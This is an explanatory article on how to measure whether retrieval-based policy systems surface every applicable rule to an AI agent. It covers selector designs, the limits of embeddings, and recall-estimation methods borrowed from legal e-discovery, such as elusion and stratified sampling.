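# Measuring whether retrieval-based policy systems surface every rule that should apply

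## What rule retrieval is and what recall measures

Rule retrieval is a way of governing an AI system that has more rules than it can usefully read at once. The operator (the company or agency that runs the system) keeps the rules in a store outside the model. When a request arrives, a component called the selector picks the rules that seem relevant and puts only those into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers or acts.

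The arrangement depends on the selector finding the rules that matter. Recall is the share of applicable rules that reached the model. It is hard to measure because nobody looked at the rules the selector missed. Lawyers who search company archives for evidence have the same difficulty, and they have worked on it for much longer.

### Why operators do not load every rule

An operator can give the model the full text of a short policy every time, but policies grow. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy prompts in commercial use already reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and sometimes exceed what the model can take in. Limited space is becoming a weaker reason to retrieve only the relevant rules, since some current models accept a million tokens. The better reason is that models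 do worse when they have more to attend to.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, all of which a program could check. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its essays with ten rules, 24% with forty, and none with eighty. No model obeyed all eighty rules in more than 2% of its essays. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test with up to 500 instructions. With all 500, the best of 20 models carried out 68% of them.

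These results are suggestive, but every rule in such a test applies at once. Most rules in a bank's policy are conditional, and in any given conversation most of them don't apply. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), another test of this kind, lists if/then rules among the things it left out. A model that cannot follow eighty rules at once might still be quite good at ignoring a thousand that don't apply.

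*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) provides more directly relevant evidence from a simulated bank with 698 documents of policies, procedures and product details, about 195,000 tokens in all. GPT-5.2 completed about 12% of the customer-service tasks with the entire collection in its prompt, about 25% when it searched the collection instead, and 33% when the researchers gave it only the documents each task required. Models have improved since then, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same banking tests, is now 51.3%. That score doesn't show whether a newer model would still do so much worse with the entire collection in its prompt.

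The most careful selector would check each rule with a separate language model call, but this takes a lot of computation. Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, measured this approach for Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. With only 36 airline policies, it took 36 model calls and about 69,000 tokens for each customer message. At the same rate, 1,500 rules would take nearly three million tokens per message. Operators therefore use selectors that need less computation, many of which compare numerical representations of texts, but these miss some of the rules that apply.

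### One request, from situation to action

One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows what a miss can do. A customer who has lost a wallet containing bank cards asks the agent to freeze a card. The situation is that request and whatever else is available when the selector runs, such as the earlier conversation and any account records the agent has already fetched. For an agent that works in many steps, each step is a separate situation. The selector compares the situation with the stored documents and returns a few, ten per search in the study's main set-up. These enter the context, and the model chooses an action.

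Under this bank's policies for the card, and given the customer's transaction history, the agent has to cancel the card rather than freeze it. If the search returns a general page about freezing cards but misses the card-specific rule, the agent may well freeze the card, as the customer asked, and nothing in its context will show that a rule is missing. A miss can also leave the agent unable to act correctly, because some of the simulated bank's software tools appear only in the documents.

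Marcovitz points out that filtering out a needed rule is worse than including an unnecessary one. The model can't recover a rule the selector has removed, but it can disregard an extra rule, which adds only a few hundred tokens.

Rules can also be lost before retrieval. Policies usually begin as prose, which a person or, increasingly, a model has to split into separate rules. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to extract every rule, split passages that contain several, and note what each rule applies to. If the model misses a rule, that rule never enters the store, so no selector can retrieve it and an audit that starts from the stored list will not reveal the gap. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a similar extraction step, requires a word-for-word quotation from the policy for every listed rule. This exposes invented rules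 but not omitted ones, and the paper still cautions that the lists can be wrong.

A rule can also reach the model and have no effect, because the model misreads or ignores it. Even when given the required documents, the best model in Shi and colleagues' tests completed only about 40% of the tasks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) distinguishes this failure from retrieval failures, and its guarantees cover only retrieval.

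Losses compound across the stages of the system. If extraction captures 95% of the applicable rules, the selector retrieves 90% of those, and the model follows 90% of the retrieved rules, then the system follows about 77% of the applicable rules. From here on, "recall" means the share of extracted applicable rules that the selector retrieves, which is 90% in this example.

### Counting pairs

The natural unit for measuring recall is a pair of one situation and one rule. Marcovitz, for example, combined 254 points in simulated airline conversations with 36 policies and had a language model judge each of the 9,144 pairs. A rule is applicable in a situation if its condition holds there, whether or not the selector retrieved it. A person or a model judges whether the condition holds, and an audit treats that judgement, called the reference label, as the truth.

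A hypothetical operator has 1,500 rules and a log of 500 situations, which makes 750,000 rule-situation pairs. The selector retrieves 20 rules per situation, or 10,000 pairs. There are 2,000 applicable pairs, an average of four rules per situation. The selector retrieves 1,800 of them.

| | Retrieved | Not retrieved (excluded pool) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not applicable | 8,200 | 739,800 | 748,000 |
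| Total | 10,000 | 740,000 | 750,000 |

Four of the standard measures come straight from this table:

- Recall is the share of applicable pairs that the selector retrieved: 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of retrieved pairs that are applicable: 1,800 of 10,000, or 18%.
- Prevalence is the share of all pairs that are applicable: 2,000 of 750,000, or about 0.27%. Lawyers call it richness.
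- Elusion is the share of the excluded pool that is in fact applicable: 200 of 740,000, or about 0.027%. Lawyers call the excluded pool the null set or the discard pile.

The complete-retrieval rate is the share of situations in which the selector retrieved every applicable rule. It can't be calculated from the table because it depends on how the misses are distributed across situations. Suppose each of the 500 situations has exactly four applicable rules. If the 200 misses fall in 200 different situations, retrieval is complete in the other 300, or 60%. If the selector missed all four rules in 50 situations, the rate is 90%. If each rule has an independent 10% chance of being missed, the expected rate is about 66%. An operator who worries that a single missing rule can make an action wrong should care about this rate at least as much as about recall.

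Low elusion can be misleading because the excluded pool is very large and almost all of it is inapplicable, whatever the selector does. Here, 99.97% of the pairs the selector left out were rightly left out, yet it missed a tenth of the applicable pairs. A selector that retrieved nothing would have an elusion of only 0.27%.

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the selector sorts correctly, is an even worse measure. The working selector scores 98.9%, while the one that retrieves nothing scores 99.7%. Grossman and Cormack (2020) make the same criticism about document searches in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion of 1% and an accuracy of 99%.

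A proven bound on misses can also mislead if it is expressed as a share of all items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari bound the missed mass, which is the number of missed relevant items divided by the number of all items, retrieved or not. If 1% of items are relevant, a proof that the missed mass is at most 0.5% guarantees a recall of only 50%. For the hypothetical operator, a proof that the selector missed at most 0.1% of all pairs would allow 750 misses, and so a recall as low as 62.5%.

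### Electronic discovery

Much of the practical experience with these measures comes from litigation. In a lawsuit in the United States and a number of other countries, one side (the requesting party) can demand relevant documents from the other (the producing party). The producing party must search its own email, messages and files and hand over whatever is responsive, meaning whatever meets the terms of the request. It may hold back privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. When the records are electronic, lawyers call this process e-discovery.

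The archives often run to millions of documents, too many for people to read. In technology-assisted review (TAR), reviewers label some documents as responsive or not, and a model trained on those labels ranks or classifies the rest. People then usually read only the documents the model picks out. In a 2011 experiment, Grossman and Cormack found that two TAR methods were at least as effective as having people read everything, with a tiny fraction of the effort. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved TAR.

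The producing party runs the search, and it may be content for an embarrassing email to stay hidden. Courts still give it considerable freedom. In a decision summarised by the law firm Sidley (2024), a US magistrate judge held that producing parties are best placed to choose their own methods, and noted that courts generally stay out of decisions about technology-assisted review (TAR) unless the requesting party shows a specific deficiency or an unreasonable process. A deficiency is hard for the requesting party to show because it has not seen the documents the search missed.

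The producing party therefore checks, or validates, its finished search and must be ready to share the results. Reed Smith's *Trust but Verify* describes validation as the information that shows the court and the requesting party that the work is complete. According to WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026), court orders and agreements between the parties may determine what validation a party must provide. Occasionally a court lets the other side check the material itself. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes an order that allowed Uber to review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' judgements of what was responsive.

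Honest searchers misjudge their own work, which is a reason to validate besides suspicion of the other side. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched records about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant and the search looked excellent to them.

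Validation uses a random sample, which is a set of items drawn by chance so that the person drawing it cannot favour convenient ones. The audit sample is the random sample of pairs, situations or documents that reviewers label to learn about recall. A confidence level of 95% means that the audit procedure would give a true statement in at least 95 of every 100 repeated audits, on average. A one-sided bound is a limit in a single direction, such as "recall is at least 85%". A certificate is a bound on recall or on missed items that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions.

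### How far the comparison carries

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat legal review and retrieval for language models as mathematically the same task, filtering items that are either relevant or not. In both, a missed item is unavailable to every later stage, and relevant items can be rare. The searcher usually also checks the results. For example, Marcovitz's reference labels came from the relevance ranker in Parlant's own engine.

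The comparison is weaker in terms of what is being audited. A producing party typically searches one fixed collection for one request or a few, so once the search is over, its recall is fixed, even if it is hard to measure. An operator with 1,500 rules has something like 1,500 standing requests, each with its own condition, and faces an endless stream of situations. A random sample from 500 logged situations supports conclusions about those 500, but the operator can extend them to next month only by assuming that the logged situations represent future traffic. A new product or a rewritten rule can suddenly make that assumption false.

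Rule retrieval also differs from document search in timing. If validation shows that a document search missed too much, the producing party can resume the search and hand over the rest. An operator who audits an agent's log finds a missed rule only after the agent has acted on the request, for example by freezing a card that it should have cancelled.

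## How a selector chooses rules and why it misses some

A selector usually has to choose among hundreds of rules without examining each one closely, so it relies on a shortcut such as similar wording, a topic label or the tool the agent is about to use. Different shortcuts miss different rules. The table lists six common designs, which operators can combine.

| Selector | What it examines | How it decides | What it tends to miss |
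|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The text of the situation and of every rule | Loads the k rules closest in meaning | Rules worded unlike the situation, and anything ranked below k |
| Condition check | The situation and one rule's condition at a time | A model answers yes or no for each rule | Rules with vague conditions, or conditions that turn on facts not yet known |
| Topic routing | The situation and a list of topics | A model picks a topic, and all its rules load | Rules filed under another topic |
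| Files the agent opens | Short descriptions of the files | The agent opens a file when it judges that it needs one | Everything in a file that stays closed |
| Tool or path trigger | The tool the agent is about to call, or the file it is editing | A fixed link from the tool or file to its rules | Rules that nobody linked, and rules about what the agent says |
| Always-included core | Nothing | The same rules load every time | Everything outside the core |

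### How the designs work in practice

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that represents the meaning of a text. The operator computes one for each rule in advance. When a situation arrives, a model called an encoder computes an embedding for it, and the selector loads the k rules whose embeddings are closest. The operator fixes k beforehand; the hypothetical operator with 1,500 rules sets it to 20. The comparison is fast, but it doesn't test whether a rule's condition holds.

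In a condition check, a model reads the situation alongside one rule at a time and answers yes or no to whether the rule applies. This approach produced the 36 calls per message that Marcovitz measured in Parlant. Every rule that gets a yes is loaded, so there is no top-k cutoff.

Topic routing needs far fewer judgements. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud research system that works much like this, except that the agent decides when to consult it. The agent calls a retrieval tool, sees a list of headers for actions such as cancelling an insured booking, and receives the full text of the entries it picks. On simulated airline tasks, Gemini 3 Pro did only marginally worse this way than with every entry in its context. This is encouraging, but the airline policy is short, and the comparison measured task completion rather than which rules the agent retrieved.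 If a router picks the wrong topic, it misses every rule under the right one, which may leave the agent with no relevant rules.

Coding agents often decide for themselves when to look something up. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested this on features of Next.js, the company's web framework, that were too new to be in the models' training data. The documentation came as a "skill", a package the agent can open when it sees a need. In 56% of test cases the agent never opened it, and the overall pass rate was 53%, the same as with no documentation. Explicitly telling the agent to use the skill raised the opening rate above 95% and the pass rate to 79%.

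Vercel then put an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation into a file that loads on every turn, and the pass rate reached 100%. The index mostly lists where to find each document, so the agent still had to open the right files, but it no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation. The test set was probably small, since every published pass rate is consistent with a set of 19 tasks, and it contained technical documentation rather than rules. Still, the agent failed to open the file in 56% of cases, which is a serious warning for any operator whose rules sit in files that the agent must decide to open.

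With tool triggers, the agent doesn't decide which rules to load. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM in which a model reads the policy ahead of time and links each passage to the tools it governs. A second step turns the passages into code that runs before every call to the linked tool. Once a rule is linked, it always loads, so misses happen when the model makes the links. With 14 airline tools, five models found between 55% and 83% of the passages that human annotators had linked to a tool. Adding irrelevant passages to the policy lowered GPT-4o's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

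The design also covers only rules that restrict a tool call. If a rule requires the agent to offer compensation for a delayed flight and the agent never attempts to, no tool call triggers the rule. Coding tools that link rules to file paths have a similar weakness. A rule linked to the payments folder will not load when the agent edits payment code in another folder.

A selector cannot miss rules in a core that every prompt includes. Such a core suits the few rules that apply almost everywhere, but an operator who keeps adding to it ends up with the overlong prompt that retrieval was meant to avoid.

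### Why an applicable rule gets left out

Rules are usually abstract and situations concrete, so the two may share no vocabulary. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia, whose neutrality policy governs how editors may describe disputed subjects. When the sentence under review describes Hamas as a "militant organization", a similarity search returns guidance on describing political movements. The rule that applies, on stating disputed characterisations in Wikipedia's own voice, ranks low because it shares few words with the sentence.

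Keyword search, the older alternative to embeddings, is even more sensitive to differences in wording. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on short descriptions of what various people like. Replacing the items in the descriptions with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses") lowered the score of a standard keyword method by more than 89% and that of one embedding model, Qwen3, by 39%.

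A selector that returns a fixed number of rules, k, will miss some whenever more than k apply. If 25 rules apply in a situation and the selector returns 20, recall there can't exceed 80%, however good the ranking is. The hypothetical operator's average of four applicable rules per situation doesn't rule this out, because a few situations could still have thirty. Some policies also have high averages. According to a condition check in the Wikipedia experiment, about 21 rules applied to a typical sentence. If the check was right, a search that returned five rules would miss about three quarters of them.

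Exceptions cause trouble when they are stored separately from the rule they modify. An airline policy that Zwerdling and colleagues quote allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers can cancel only if they bought insurance. If an extraction step stores these as separate rules and the selector retrieves only the insurance rule, the agent will refuse an uninsured economy passenger who booked an hour ago and can cite a real rule as the reason.

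Requirements can also be spread across several documents. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) distinguish relevant passages from sufficient ones. A company's security policy may require periodic reviews of who has access to its systems without specifying who carries them out or how often. Those details may be in another document that uses different terms. If the selector finds only the first passage, the result is relevant but doesn't give the agent enough information to act correctly.

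Some facts emerge only later in a conversation. Choi and colleagues mention a customer who asks about baggage and then wants to cancel. A selector that runs only once, on the first message, has no information indicating that the cancellation rules are needed. Running it again after each message and account lookup fixes this but takes more compute. Even this fails when the agent needs the rule to know which fact to look for. If a rule covers accounts with a recent fraud alert, and nothing else prompts the agent to check for alerts, the alert never enters the context and the selector has no basis for retrieving the rule.

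### Whether embeddings are too small

Researchers have recently studied whether embedding selectors also face a mathematical limit. An embedding has a fixed number of entries, called its dimension, which may be too few to represent every combination of rules separately. Weller and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem.

Suppose the selector returns k of n rules, and each embedding has d numbers. Suppose also that every possible set of k rules must be the top result for some situation, with each rule in the set outscoring every rule outside it by at least 2γ. For any two different sets, the first contains some rule A that the second lacks, and the second contains some rule B that the first lacks. A must outscore B by at least 2γ in the first set's situation, and B must outscore A by at least 2γ in the second set's situation. Because all embeddings have length 1, the two situations'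 embeddings must be at least 2γ apart.

Every set therefore needs its own ball of radius γ, and no two balls can overlap. All of them have to fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ sets. When the number of possible sets is larger than that, some sets cannot be the top result for any situation, however the encoder is trained.

Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which makes the limit 11ᵈ. Being able to return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a billion would then take more than 6,000 dimensions, while the largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096. A much smaller store of 1,500 rules, with k = 20, has about 10⁴⁵ possible sets, but the minimum is only 44 dimensions. Practical requirements are higher, but even ten times that number would fit in an ordinary 768-dimensional embedding. A real operator also needs only a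 tiny fraction of those sets.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved how many dimensions are enough. An embedding needs a dimension roughly proportional to k times the logarithm of n to get close to the largest gap that any number of dimensions would allow. Multiplying the number of rules by ten would raise this requirement by only about a third.

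Yet embedding models fail on very simple tasks. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. Leading models found fewer than 20% of the answers even when they returned 100 descriptions per question. On a version with just 46 descriptions, the models still missed some answers when they returned 20 per question. Dimension can't explain the failure on the small version, because 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers fitted embeddings directly to the correct answers, without any text.

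In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the query encoder. They kept the document embeddings in 20 retrieval datasets fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each query. These ideal embeddings gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets, while actual encoders rarely exceeded 50% and were often below 25%. The test was strict because the selector could return only as many documents as there were correct ones, but even with 100 returned, the encoders' average recall stayed below the ceiling set by the ideal embeddings.

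Extra training did not produce high recall on new queries. Wikum and colleagues trained two encoders on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose correct documents often share few keywords with the query, until recall on the training queries reached 96% and 98%. On new queries from the same subjects, recall was 15% and 25%. Operators therefore have reason to distrust any recall figure computed on the examples used to train the selector. The paper also proves that some retrieval tasks a small network could perform perfectly would take a broad class of training methods exponentially many steps to learn.

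Some evidence suggests that embedding capacity does limit retrieval. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed patterns of relevance that need exponentially large embeddings if each text gets one, but only modest ones if each text gets several. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to too few embedding dimensions. However, product catalogues are usually much larger than rule stores, and it is hard to tell by inspection whether an embedding was too small or the encoder misplaced the query. For a store of 1,500 rules, the encoder seems the more likely cause of missed rules, and a longer embedding is unlikely to help much.

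A language model that reads the texts directly avoids the problem. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions and 1,000 questions in one prompt, it answered every question correctly.

### Task-Aligned Retrieval

Sun and colleagues applied direct reading to rules. Their method, Task-Aligned Retrieval, selects rules by which conditions hold instead of which text is most similar. A language model first converts a policy document into rules, each with a condition, an action and a word-for-word source passage. To do this, the model finds the passages that give instructions, splits them into single rules, rewrites vague conditions so that someone could check them, and merges duplicates. A program then checks the result against the source.

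A model receives an input and one rule's name, condition and category tags, and answers whether the input satisfies the condition. The prompt leaves out the rule's action, because an appealing action may lead the model to answer yes when the condition does not hold. A separate step then gives the model doing the task only the actions of the rules that got a yes.

The researchers tried the method in three domains. The first was a set of 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaking the neutrality policy, which the model had to rewrite. The others were 164 programming problems, with PEP 8 (the standard style guide for the Python language) as the policy, and 156 questions about whether basketball transactions were legal under the NBA's labour agreement. They compared the method with similarity search over passages of 500 characters, with loading all the rules, and with loading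 none. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4 doing the tasks:

| | No rules | Best similarity search | All rules | Task-Aligned Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality violations fixed | 32.7% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| Python style score (maximum 10) | 9.12 | 9.21 | 9.32 | 9.36 |
| Basketball questions fully correct | 42.9% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 44.2% |

The paper's strongest result is on neutrality, where its method fixed 73 sentences, compared with 65 for the best similarity search and 68 with all rules loaded. A language model scored the rewrites. Two people also rated 40 of the cases without knowing which method produced each rewrite, and they ranked the three methods in the same order. Their ratings showed a statistically significant advantage over similarity search but not over loading all the rules. The paper lists 119 rules in its final set but 131 in the test that loaded them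 all, so the two conditions may not have used identical rules.

The method helped less in the other domains. Python style rules often match visible features of the code, so similarity search already finds many of them. On basketball questions about a single transaction, the method scored 65.6%, compared with 55.7% for the best similarity search. On questions about two or more transactions, it did worse than a similarity search that returned ten passages. Those questions require the model to combine several rules as well as find them.

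Two further tests on the neutrality cases suggest that the wording of the question matters. When the researchers asked the model whether each rule was relevant and also showed it the action, the share of violations fixed fell to 63.6%, about the same as with all rules loaded. With a smaller model doing the rewriting, similarity search over the extracted rules fixed 54.2% of violations and the condition check fixed 64.5%. The condition check loaded about 33 rules per sentence, compared with 21 for similarity search, which may explain some of the difference.

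Sun and colleagues measured task success but not recall, because nobody labelled which rules applied to each sentence. Their results also show why task success can't stand in for recall. The model fixed fewer violations with all the rules loaded than with the condition check, even though loading every rule gives 100% recall by construction. It still fixed a third of the violations with no rules loaded, when recall is zero.

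The method's recall may suffer because its prompt instructs the model to answer no when a case is borderline or uncertain, or when the decision would need information missing from the input. This keeps the list short but leaves out rules that might apply. An operator who agrees with Marcovitz that a missing rule does more harm than an unnecessary one would want uncertain cases to count as yes. The method also takes as much compute as any other that checks every rule separately.

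### Rules lost before selection

A selector can't retrieve a rule that extraction left out of the store. The share of applicable rules that surface is therefore the share that were extracted multiplied by the share of those that the selector retrieves. Omissions from extraction are hard to check for because inspecting the stored list doesn't show which rules are missing.

Sun and colleagues include a coverage check. For every instructional passage the model found in the first stage, a program tests whether at least one finished rule quotes text that overlaps at least half of the passage. Passages that fail go back for another attempt, and if they fail again, the program logs them and drops them from the final set. Coverage for the neutrality policy was above 94%. But the check covers only passages the model found, so an instruction it overlooked in the first stage doesn't lower the score.

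A better check is to compare the output with what human readers find. For *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), two people marked the passages that contain rules in four policy documents, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The paper's system produced a matching rule for 55% of the marked passages in a section of the EU's AI Act, 71% in a US government framework for managing AI risk, 75% in Microsoft's standard for responsible AI and 76% in the US health privacy rule. The 55% figure comes from only 20 passages and could be off by 20 percentage points either way. Better models improve the results, and GPT-5-mini reached 94% in a separate test.

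Several steps lose rules. An optional early filter looks for words that signal an obligation, such as "must", and so drops obligations phrased in other ways or spread over several bullet points. Cross-references and nested exceptions lead to rules with the wrong scope or a missing qualifier. Removing duplicates lowered coverage from 94% to 89% in the GPT-5-mini test. In one case the system merged two requirements from the AI Act. One was to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The other was to state in the processing records why sensitive personal data were necessary. The merger loses a duty unless the surviving rule keeps both.

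Even the human comparison may overstate the system's coverage. It counts a passage as covered once a single rule matches it, so the system can miss two of a passage's three rules without lowering its score. The annotators also appear to have worked from passages that the system had already picked as candidates. If so, anything it discarded earlier would not count as a miss. An operator can avoid both problems by having people list every rule on random pages of the original policy, without looking at the store, and check how many of those rules the store contains.

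## Estimating recall from a sample of what was left out

To calculate recall exactly, the hypothetical operator would have to label all 740,000 pairs in its excluded pool. Auditors instead label a random sample and scale up the result. E-discovery specialists disagree about where to draw that sample from. In one Irish lawsuit, two ways of sampling the same document review gave recall estimates of 94% and 65%.

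### Three estimators

In technology-assisted review (TAR), reviewers usually work down the model's ranking until they are finding few responsive documents. By then, they have coded F documents as responsive (found), rejected J, and left U unreviewed.

The cheapest estimate comes from an elusion sample, a random sample of the unreviewed documents only. If a share e of the sample is responsive, there are about U × e responsive documents that nobody has seen, and

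recall ≈ F / (F + U × e)

An auditor can instead draw a simple random sample from the whole collection and label it afresh. If r of the sampled documents are responsive, and the review had found h of those, then

recall ≈ h / r

This doesn't rely on the earlier coding being right, but it wastes labelling effort when responsive documents are rare, because most of the labelled documents have no effect on the result.

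A stratified sample takes a separate random sample from each group. If the responsive shares of these samples are p(F), p(J) and p(U), then

recall ≈ F × p(F) / (F × p(F) + J × p(J) + U × p(U))

The elusion formula is the same formula with p(F) set to 1 and p(J) set to 0. It assumes that every document the reviewers coded as responsive is responsive, and that none of the documents they rejected are. If either assumption is false, the estimate is too high.

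### An example with five million documents

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses a hypothetical case to show how large the error can be. Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, wrote the article for ACEDS, a professional association. In his example, reviewers have read one million of the five million documents in a collection.

| | Coded responsive | Rejected | Never reviewed |
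|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample size | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest's table gives totals of 530,000 responsive documents overall and 640 in the samples, but its entries add up to 605,000 and 690. Both totals would be right if the middle sample had contained 150 responsive documents instead of 200, so they may be left over from an earlier draft. Recall would be 42% with the total of 530,000. The article's text gives 37%, which uses the correct sum of 605,000.

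Nearly all of the gap comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents wrongly coded as responsive lowers the estimate from 76% to 74%, while correcting only for the 300,000 wrongly rejected ones lowers it to 40%. The example is extreme, since 40% of the documents the reviewers rejected were responsive. But even if only 5% were, the stratified estimate would be 66%, ten points below the elusion estimate, because this review rejected three documents for every one it found.

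A simple random sample of 3,000 documents would also give about 37%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 2.6 points for the stratified sample of the same size. But with the stratified sample, the auditor must multiply each sample's responsive share by the size of its group. Pooling the counts, 450 out of 690, would give 65%.

### The 2024 comparison

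O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested elusion sampling on 169,000 documents from a lawsuit claiming about US$1 billion over the accounts of a failed Irish insurer. Ten barristers, working in pairs, searched the documents for ten broad topics. The plan was to search each topic twice, once with a tool developed by Grossman and Cormack and once with a leading commercial tool. The barristers were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant.

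For the commercial tool, the barristers who had done the search then labelled an elusion sample, as the tool's maker recommends. Independent reviewers labelled the same sample. Separately, an independent reviewer labelled a stratified sample without knowing how anyone had coded the documents. The researchers call this blind review a confusion test, after the confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect classifications. They divided the collection into 11 groups according to which search had reached a document and how the barristers had coded it. They sampled 1,600 documents from the group that neither search had reached and 400 from each of the other ten.

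The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so only six topics have a stratified estimate. A companion paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, gives the same elusion results but different stratified ones. These are the recall estimates for the commercial tool:

| Topic | Elusion, original reviewers | Elusion, independent reviewers | Stratified (O'Halloran) | Stratified (Harbison) |
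|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

The original reviewers' elusion estimate is 16 to 36 percentage points higher than O'Halloran and colleagues' stratified estimate on five of the six topics, and 14 points lower on topic 4. With the companion paper's figures, the difference on topic 3 almost disappears, but neither paper explains why the two sets of figures differ. Neither paper gives margins of error for these estimates. The formula printed in both papers adds up sample counts without including group sizes, although O'Halloran and colleagues say they followed a court protocol that weights by group size.

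A simple count supports the main finding without relying on the stratified test. On topic 1, the barristers coded about 13,200 documents as relevant with the commercial tool. If that were 94% of the total, there would be about 14,000 relevant documents, but the barristers coded about 19,300 as relevant with the other tool. Some of those may have been borderline, since Harbison and colleagues noticed that reviewers seemed more willing to accept doubtful documents with that tool. But for the 94% figure to be correct, more than a quarter of the 19,300 would have to be wrongly coded.

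Harbison and colleagues blame the reviewers' incentives. The reviewers know that the search is nearly over and that a sample with few relevant documents will make their work look complete, so they judge the sample more strictly than they judged documents during the search. The definition of topic 6 was ambiguous, so they could justify rejecting nearly everything, and the two elusion estimates were 98% and 100%.

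But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the independent reviewers did no better. Their elusion estimates were on average 22 points away from O'Halloran and colleagues' stratified estimates, compared with 23 for the original reviewers. On topic 10, which has no stratified estimate, the same sample gave a recall estimate of 89% with one set of reviewers and 15% with the other.

Small disagreements about relevance can greatly change a recall estimate because each relevant document in an elusion sample represents many unreviewed ones. On topic 9, the commercial tool had found about 1,100 relevant documents and left about 164,000 unreviewed. In a sample of 2,400, each relevant document would represent nearly 70. Around twenty more relevant labels would lower the recall estimate from 91% to 40%.

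The comparison therefore shows that elusion estimates can be badly wrong, but not how much of the error came from ignoring rejected documents, because the stratified test changed three things at once: the groups sampled, the labellers and what the labellers knew. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Grossman and Cormack were testing their own tool, and the rest of the team worked for the consultancy running the plaintiff's document search. They wanted to convince the court that this tool was at least as good as the commercial one. That interest matters most for the ranking of the tools, but a validation method that lowered the commercial tool's score also helped their case.

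### The case for elusion tests

Elusion tests remain popular for practical reasons, which Lilith Bat-Leah of the e-discovery company Epiq sets out in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. The usual alternative used to be a control set, a random sample of the whole collection that reviewers label and keep out of the model's training data. When few documents are responsive, a control set has to be very large to contain enough of them. An elusion test needs fewer labels, lets the model train on nearly everything the reviewers have read, and produces a number that lawyers find easy to understand.

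In one of Bat-Leah's examples, reviewers have found 4,000 responsive documents and left 100,000 unread. An elusion sample of 1,078 unread documents contains three responsive ones, which puts recall between 83% and 99% at 95% confidence. A control set could estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, a somewhat narrower range, but it would need about 5,000 documents, nearly five times as many.

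Bat-Leah also warns against choosing a sample size by habit. Suppose five documents in a sample of 383 are responsive, which means that between 400 and 3,000 of the 100,000 unread documents are probably responsive. If the reviewers had already found 30,000 responsive documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If they had found 4,000, the same sample gives a range of 57% to 91%.

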